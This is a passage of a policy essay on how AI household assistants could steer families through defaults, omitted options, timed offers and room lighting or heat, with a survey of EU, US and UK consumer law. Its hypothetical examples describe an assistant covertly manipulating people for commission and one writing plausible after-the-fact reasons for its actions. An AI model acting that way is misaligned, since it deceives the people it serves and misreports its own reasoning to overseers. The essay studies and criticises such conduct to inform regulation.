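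A rule separating the company that arranges the options from the companies that profit from them is easier to check than a duty of loyalty. In medicine, for comparison, some Swiss cantons let doctors sell the drugs they prescribe and others don't. Boris Kaiser and Christian Schmid estimated in 2016 that permission to sell raised drug costs by about 34% per patient. Doctors had a professional duty of loyalty in both groups of cantons, so the duty alone apparently didn't cancel out the incentive.

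Under such a separation, the company that selects the dinners would take no money from restaurants or delivery services. It could still schedule the curry, but it would have no reason to prefer the one with the highest commission. The family would probably have to pay a subscription, though, and some families would rather have a free assistant that sometimes recommends an overpriced meal. A company that depends on subscriptions could also learn to flatter people into renewing, so other norms are needed to address the incentives that remain.

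### Surroundings staged for people with dementia

People in dementia care have been staging whole environments for residents' benefit for years. The best-known example is De Hogeweyk, a care home in the Dutch town of Weesp that looks like a small neighbourhood. Its residents, who have severe dementia, live in shared houses and can walk to a supermarket, a restaurant and a theatre, but they can't leave the grounds unaccompanied.

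Critics have compared it to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his town is a television set. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the supermarket sells real food and outsiders can eat in the restaurant. Defenders can also argue that the alternative is often a locked ward with long corridors and little to do. Still, the design makes a locked institution feel less like one, and some residents may not understand that they are confined.

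A care home in Düsseldorf put up an imitation bus stop because distressed residents sometimes set off for homes or families that no longer existed, and staff had to call the police to find them. Residents could now sit at the stop and wait for a bus that never came. After a while, a member of staff would invite them in for coffee, and by then many had forgotten that they wanted to leave.

The best argument for the bus stop is that the truth may do no good. A woman who hears that her husband is dead may grieve as if for the first time, forget, and ask again an hour later. In a 2006 survey by Ian James and colleagues, nearly all of 112 care workers admitted lying to residents. A small group of people with dementia, interviewed by other researchers, mostly thought lies were acceptable if they were in the person's best interests.

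The psychologist Tom Kitwood took the other side, listing "treachery", by which he meant deceiving people to distract or control them, among the practices that harm people with dementia. A resident who sees through the bus stop may stop trusting the staff, and lying can become a habit that saves staff time more than it spares residents distress. The evidence of benefit is also thin. A Cochrane review of disguised doors and similar barriers (Price and colleagues, 2001) found no controlled trials.

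These cases support staging only under conditions that a household assistant doesn't meet. The residents can no longer keep themselves safe or remember an explanation. Relatives and inspectors can see the bus stop, and nobody earns a commission when a resident sits there. The family in the kitchen can understand an explanation, so the operator can ask before using the lights to influence them. The difference between the supermarket and the bus stop also matters for the family. Filling the house with good food changes what is really there, while pretending a restaurant is closed deceives them.

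### People who ask to be steered

Some adults will give up flexibility to protect themselves from their own later decisions. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that they couldn't draw on until a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% opened one, although it paid no extra interest. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

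Someone might ask a household assistant to stop offering deliveries after nine in the evening and to leave biscuits out of the weekly order. The assistant would then be choosing the options, the timing and what lies within reach, but it would be hard to call this manipulation because the person set the goal and knows about the method.

At ten o'clock one night in March, the same person asks for a pizza. Easy resistance suggests that the assistant should order it. But a limit that the person can lift just by asking does little to restrain them, and they asked for the limit because they expected to feel this way. Loyalty doesn't settle the matter either, because the assistant would have to choose between what the person wanted in January and what they want in March.

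A delay is a reasonable compromise. Many gambling sites let customers lower their deposit limit at once but make them wait a day before raising it. The assistant could similarly lift the limit the next day, or at once if the person confirms that something unusual has happened. The person would still control the rule but couldn't drop it on impulse, and they could still order from the pizzeria by phone.

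Consent of this kind should be specific. Someone who agrees to "wellbeing mode" while setting up a speaker hasn't agreed to dim lights at dinner, either for themselves or for a lodger in the same home. If an operator turned the mode on by default, it would learn little about who wants it from seeing who leaves it on, because people tend to keep defaults.

### Teaching skills instead

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argue for boosting, their term for improving people's ability to make their own decisions. People keep the skills they learn this way, whereas a nudge usually stops working when the architect removes it. A boost also requires people's cooperation, because they have to learn the skill themselves.

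Martins Fritzen (2023) argues in a master's thesis, *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, that nudges can wrong people by infantilising them as well as by manipulating them. Tests of whether a nudge benefits people tend to overlook this complaint. A family that always gets a good dinner from its assistant may still gradually lose the habit of deciding what to eat.

Asking an AI for a comparison table, which sharply reduced sponsored recommendations in the flight experiment, is a good example of a boost. Families could also learn to ask what the assistant left out and who pays it. But skills take time and attention to learn, and few people would make that effort for the many choices worth only a few dollars, such as which electricity plan to pick in Sacramento. People also can't learn to sense why a room is warm. Boosting is therefore more promising for large or repeated decisions than as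 a general replacement for good defaults.

### Two designs

Piumsomboon's Self++ is a design for AI in extended reality, meaning headsets and glasses that add things to people's view or remove things from it. Because these devices can hide a product as well as highlight it, they raise many of the same problems as a room under an AI's control. The design's three principles are that people should be able to see how the system is influencing them, that its help should change and fade as they become more capable, and that they should be able to refuse or reverse what it does.

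In the role Piumsomboon calls Choice Architect, the system might highlight groceries that fit a diet the wearer has chosen. It would have to show that the highlight comes from the system, explain it and let the wearer decline it. In another example, a calendar highlights weeks for recovery and asks for confirmation before the person overrides a rest day. That extra step resembles the ones Amazon made people go through to cancel Prime, except that it protects the person's own goal.

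Self++ also calls for a simple control that shows people what the system has removed, and a household assistant could have one. If asked what it left out, the assistant might say that it skipped 300 meals for price or distance and another 40 because the restaurants pay no commission. The room could have a button that restores the light and temperature the family chose. These controls would make omissions and staging much easier to notice, but only if the operator's software reports them accurately, so someone outside the company would still have to check it.

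Fading help is the principle most likely to conflict with an operator's revenue, because a company that earns money each time people rely on its assistant loses money when it teaches them to manage without it. Users may not always want the help to fade either. Piumsomboon cites an experiment with augmented reality in construction work in which giving people less control reduced both their workload and their sense of autonomy. Self++ is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that a system built this way leaves people freer.

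Koralus wants AI to act more like a good philosophy tutor than a salesperson. A good tutor asks the questions a student has overlooked and lets the student draw the conclusion. Before a family signs up for a year of meal deliveries, such an assistant might ask how often they expect to be away. If the question changes their minds, the decision is still their own, as it would be if they had thought of the question themselves.

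Questions such as "Have you seen what's most popular today?" can also steer people, so whoever chooses the questions is still a choice architect. Koralus accepts this and requires that the system aim to help people reach a judgement they would stand by. Outsiders cannot easily verify that aim, so he adds conditions on ownership. Users should control how their assistant is set up, keep their deliberations private, and be able to choose among competing systems. These conditions go further than Self++ towards meeting Pettit's concern because they limit what the operator can do.

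Koralus also recognises that people can't question everything. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to consider whether another table might have better company. Likewise, if a hungry person wants the usual curry and no discussion, an assistant that respected them would order it and save its questions for decisions such as a yearly contract.

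## What the law already requires

A household assistant that orders dinner, suggests meals and runs the heating already falls under consumer law, privacy law and, in the European Union, the AI Act. Legislators did not write any of these laws for a single system that does all three tasks. Most of the rules concern contracts, advertisements or screens, so they cover some kinds of control much better than others.

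### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system that influences people if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
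3. They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A kitchen warmed to sell food might meet the first condition. People can feel the warmth, so it isn't subliminal like an image shown too briefly to see, but they don't know why the room is warm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give background sounds or images that alter a person's mood as an example of manipulation, if significant harm follows. Light and temperature could work the same way. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out.

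The operator doesn't have to intend the harm. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback. An algorithm that learned by itself to ask about dinner when people are hungry could meet the first condition.

The third condition is hard to prove when the effect is small. Suppose steering raises a family's chance of ordering from 30% to 34%. Of every 34 orders, 30 would have happened anyway, so the chance that steering caused any particular order is about 12%.

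Significant harm is even harder to prove. Under the guidelines, it depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether effects accumulate. A family that loses 40 cents a week on washing powder loses only about $21 a year. A regulator could argue that the Act also covers harm to groups, and that ten million such losses are significant together. But the Act's preamble accepts common, lawful advertising practices, which makes this argument harder, so a regulator would probably choose a stronger case first.

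Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative techniques. Suppose an assistant learns that a man with dementia accepts every offer, and it sells him 60 deliveries a month. If the cost seriously harmed him, the ban would probably apply, and the operator could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The ban would not cover an assistant that waits until a healthy adult is hungry before making an offer, because ordinary hunger is not a listed vulnerability.

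Both bans cover all four kinds of control, but only in serious cases. The law firm Linklaters says that the Act predates AI shopping agents and has no provisions for them.

### Platforms, connected products and personal data

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to decide freely, even if no significant harm results. The European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including making one choice more prominent, asking again after a user has already decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

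An online platform, however, is a service that stores information for its users and shares it with the public, such as a marketplace or a social network. Amazon's shop qualifies, but an assistant that orders from a few delivery companies may not, and a thermostat doesn't. Article 25 also leaves out practices that EU privacy law or unfair-practices law already covers. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from SVRV, Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, calls for clearer law partly because it is uncertain which cases Article 25 still covers.

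The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers thermostats. It lets people access the data their connected products generate and share it with another company. Article 4(4) forbids the company that holds the data from making these rights unduly difficult to use, for example by presenting the choices in a "non-neutral manner". The Act also covers voice assistants when they interact with a connected product.

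This rule applies only to choices about data, so it doesn't cover what a family orders for dinner. The family could still use the Data Act to obtain the thermostat's record of every temperature change and compare it with their orders. They probably couldn't obtain the assistant's estimate of when they are hungriest, because the Act generally excludes information that a company infers from the data. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Data Act, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act as "narrow by design".

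EU privacy law offers a stronger, little-known protection. Under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation, anyone can object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company then has to stop. A family member or lodger could use this right to prevent the assistant from using a record of when they say yes to time its offers. But the right is an opt-out, so the default favours the operator.

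### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices is much broader. It covers anything a trader does, on a screen or elsewhere, that is directly connected with promoting or selling a product to consumers, so dimming a lamp to sell a curry would count. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it "a general safety net".

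The directive's clearest rules for an assistant cover the options it presents. A trader may not hide the commercial purpose of a recommendation if hiding it is likely to affect what people buy. A company that answers a search query must disclose any payment for a higher ranking, whatever technology it uses to present the results. This ranking rule probably applies if the family asks what they can order tonight. If the assistant brings up dinner first, a regulator would have to rely on the more general rule about hidden purposes, because nobody has made a query.

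A separate directive on consumer rights sets some of the rules on defaults. A company can't deliver a curry that nobody ordered and demand payment. It also can't add an extra charge through a preselected option. If an assistant added batteries to a toy order and charged for them because the customer didn't object, the customer could get the money back. A standing order is different, because the family agreed to it. Since June 2026, traders have had to provide a simple online function for withdrawing from many contracts, but people generally have no right to withdraw from buying food that spoils quickly.

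On timing, the directive bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. A speaker that asks about dinner four times in an evening might fall under this ban, but a single well-timed question would not. The directive also lets authorities consider whether a trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, which could include a bereavement but not ordinary hunger at dinnertime.

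Staging falls under the general clause, which bans practices that breach professional diligence and materially distort the behaviour of the average consumer. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about loans sold with insurance, the EU's highest court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But a bias alone doesn't make a practice unfair, and someone still has to show that the practice was likely to distort choices. There is no good evidence on whether kitchen lighting does so.

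### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal is not yet law. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU will discuss it next. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

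The rules on AI agents fit the household assistant best. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that a company offering software that makes contracts for consumers would have to let them choose how independently it acts. The first time they used it, people would have to pick one of three levels:

- They confirm every contract.
- They confirm only certain kinds, for example those above a maximum price.
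- They confirm nothing, and the agent makes contracts by itself.

People could change the level at any time. They would have to make an active choice at the start, so the operator couldn't make full autonomy the default and rely on their inattention. But the proposal would still allow someone to choose the third level in January and not think about it again until the bank statement arrived.

Another rule concerns information about the agent's commercial relationships. Dolejš quotes Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, as saying the aim is to prevent "double agents". The rule would help with paid placement, the part of the option set that customers find hardest to check.

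The proposal would also ban deceptive or manipulative online interfaces. Article 10 is worded much like the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. A new blacklist names ten practices that would always be unfair, including giving a false impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, adds repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which would cover a voice assistant that keeps asking "are you sure?"

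It is less clear whether Article 10 covers a lamp. EU law usually defines an online interface as software, including websites and apps. The program that dims the lamp is software, but a court might decide that the light itself is not part of the interface. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the act as a whole covers offline practices too, but the Commission could add only digital practices to the blacklist on its own. If companies began using room temperature to sell food, banning that practice by name might require a new law.

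Article 17 would mainly require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports that the Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. The experiments on defaults suggest that the choice between opt-in and opt-out could make a very large difference to how many people have these features on.

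The Commission also left out a rule on timing. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in its impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on advertising protects only minors and sensitive data, such as health information, so it would not cover an operator that uses ordinary purchase records to find the hour when a tired adult gives in.

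### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, including in people's homes. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. An assistant's description of a paid recommendation as "my pick" could meet that test.

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test fits hidden steering better than the AI Act does. People can't easily avoid an influence they can't notice, and under the FTC's 1980 policy statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. A loss of 40 cents a week in each of ten million homes might therefore count as substantial injury. The operator could reply that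 commissions pay for an assistant that families get for free, and the FTC would have to show that the losses were greater than the benefits.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It has stronger powers under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which it used in the Amazon Prime case. The act covers online sales where the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance, as with the family's scheduled curry. The seller must disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

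In 2024 the FTC adopted a more detailed rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The agency has since started work on a replacement. A 1973 rule, written for book clubs and similar plans, is still in force. Under these plans, a seller announces a product and sends it unless the customer refuses. The rule gives customers at least ten days to decide, which is more practical for books than for fresh meals.

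State laws fill some gaps. Under California's privacy law, consent is invalid if a company obtains it through a "dark pattern", which the law defines as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. Colorado has a similar rule. Both concern consent to the use of data, so they don't restrict how an assistant presents meals. California's automatic renewal law requires companies to let people cancel in the medium they used to sign up, or the one they usually use to deal with the company. This could mean that someone who subscribed by talking to a speaker can cancel by talking to it.

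Congress has considered a duty of loyalty as well. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026) describes a bill from July that would require large platforms to admit outside AI agents and to keep their own agents loyal to users. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The United Kingdom

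Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair practices in much the same terms as the EU directive, but it defines vulnerability more broadly, to include people's circumstances as well as their age, health and credulity. A regulator could use this against an operator that targets people who have just lost a job, and perhaps against one that deliberately waits until people are exhausted. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover under the act, as the law firm TLT notes.

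The act's subscription rules require clear information before people sign up, reminders before payments renew, cooling-off periods, and a way to cancel without unnecessary steps. The government has postponed them until at least autumn 2026. They would apply to a monthly fee for the assistant and possibly to a weekly curry order that continues until someone cancels it, but not to the room temperature the assistant sets while the family decides whether to cancel.

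The CMA has also published guidance on AI agents. It expects businesses to monitor their agents and act quickly when something goes wrong. Cripps, another law firm, says the CMA will not accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as a mitigating factor. Mills and Sætra made a similar argument about responsibility for automated nudges.

### Rules for a slot machine

Gambling law is more direct. Since October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission has required each spin of an online slot game to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay, features that speed up play, and sounds or images that celebrate a payout no larger than the stake. In 2025, the government limited stakes on these games to £5 a spin, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

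These numbers limit how fast anyone can gamble:

maximum staked per hour = (3,600 / seconds per spin) × maximum stake.

A player limited to one £5 bet every 2.5 seconds can stake at most £7,200 an hour. On fixed-odds betting terminals, the touchscreen machines in British betting shops, the limit is £2 every 20 seconds, or £360 an hour.

An inspector can test the first rule, a minimum spin time, with a stopwatch. Nobody has to prove that a particular player lost control, that the designer intended this, or that a shorter spin would have changed the player's decision. Researchers still disagree about how much slower play helps, so a rule that is easy to check may be less effective than intended. A game can also comply with the rule and still have other features that keep people playing.

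### What a rule for homes could specify

A household assistant does far more than a slot machine, so legislators could not regulate it with a single number. But they could require features that an inspector can test.

One possible rule would require a manual override for heat and light on the wall of every room. It would work without an account or the operator's servers and keep its setting until somebody changed it. The Xcel lockout suggests that the law would need an exception for electricity grid emergencies, which could have a time limit and require the operator to tell people in advance. Door locks would need a separate rule to ensure that people can always get out without letting everybody else in.

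Another is a log of what the system changed and why. For one evening, part of it might look like this:

| Time | What the system did | Reason | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | Delayed the dinner question by 30 minutes | Predicted more orders at 17:30 | Commission |
| 17:10 | Raised the kitchen from 20 to 22 degrees | The family's own routine | Comfort |
| 17:30 | Mentioned 3 of 343 meals | Removed 300 for price or distance and 40 for paying no commission | Convenience and commission |

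The system would have to record the reason for an action at the time it acted, because a language model that wrote the explanation afterwards could produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the decision. For a learning algorithm, the log could record the goal and the predictions that led the system to select one action over another.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an AI agent agreed to before buying something and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. A log for the home could use part of this technology, but it would have to cover the physical surroundings too. It would also show in detail when people come home and what they do there, which an abusive partner could misuse. To reduce that risk, residents could have separate access to entries about themselves, and the operator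 could delete entries after a few months.

Disclosure of paid placement would have to work in speech, because someone chopping onions with their back to a screen can't see a label on it. The assistant could state the payment and its amount just before the suggestion, so that people know about it before they start thinking about the food.

A separate rule for staging could bar software that controls heat and light from using sales data or pursuing a sales goal unless a resident has specifically asked for this. An inspector could examine the software's inputs, then check whether rooms are systematically warmer or dimmer just before an offer than at similar times without one. This is simpler than proving that warmth increases curry sales. Customers would lose little, because a heating system can keep them comfortable without data on what they bought.

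### Coverage and gaps

The table shows what each set of rules covers. "In principle" means a general clause could apply but no specific rule covers the practice.

| Rules | Defaults | Options | Timing | Staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | If harm is significant | If harm is significant | If harm is significant | If harm is significant |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | On platforms | On platforms | Repeated prompts on platforms | No |
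| EU Data Act, Article 4(4) | Data choices only | Data choices only | Data choices only | No |
| EU right to object to marketing | No | Personalised offers | Personalised offers | If it uses personal data for marketing |
| EU unfair-practices and consumer-rights law | Unordered goods, extra charges | Paid ranking, misleading claims | Pestering | In principle |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Agent's autonomy | Commercial relationships | Repeated prompts | Unclear |
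| US federal consumer law | Recurring charges | Deception | In principle | In principle |
| California and Colorado rules | Data consent; renewals in California | Data consent | No | No |
| UK 2024 act | Subscriptions | Misleading claims | Vulnerable circumstances | In principle |
| British online slot rules | No autoplay | Maximum stake | Minimum spin time | No celebration of losses |

Physical surroundings are the largest gap in the law. The broad consumer laws could apply to them, but no regulator has a specific rule to enforce in an ordinary home, and a family would struggle to prove what the lights did. Some proposals for stronger law also leave out physical surroundings. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, wants the definition of commercial practices to include every influence and design that people encounter online, which would not cover the temperature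 of a kitchen. British regulators have begun to look at the subject. The law firm Reed Smith reports that their joint forum will study "consumer robotics and physical AI" in 2026 and 2027.

Harm that adds up from many small effects is also hard to address under these laws. Most of them apply only if a practice materially distorted a decision or seriously harmed somebody, and steering someone to a slightly worse dinner does neither. EDRi (2026) proposes that the law count friction that builds up across several steps and require companies to prove their designs are fair. The same idea could apply to small effects that add up over a year of buying dinners and washing powder.

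A company could try to prove this by comparing homes, but not by examining one suggestion at a time. Suppose the law required an operator with ten million customers to give a random 1% of them, or 100,000 homes, an assistant that ignores commissions, and to report how their yearly spending differs from that of other customers. If spending typically varies between homes by $2,000 (one standard deviation), about 73,000 homes with that assistant would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $21 a year.

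Higher spending wouldn't prove harm, because an assistant that finds better food may also sell more of it. But the operator would still have to show that people were getting something they wanted for the money. A small company with 50,000 customers, half of them with the neutral assistant, could reliably detect only spending differences of about $50 a year or more, so regulators might have to pool results from several companies.
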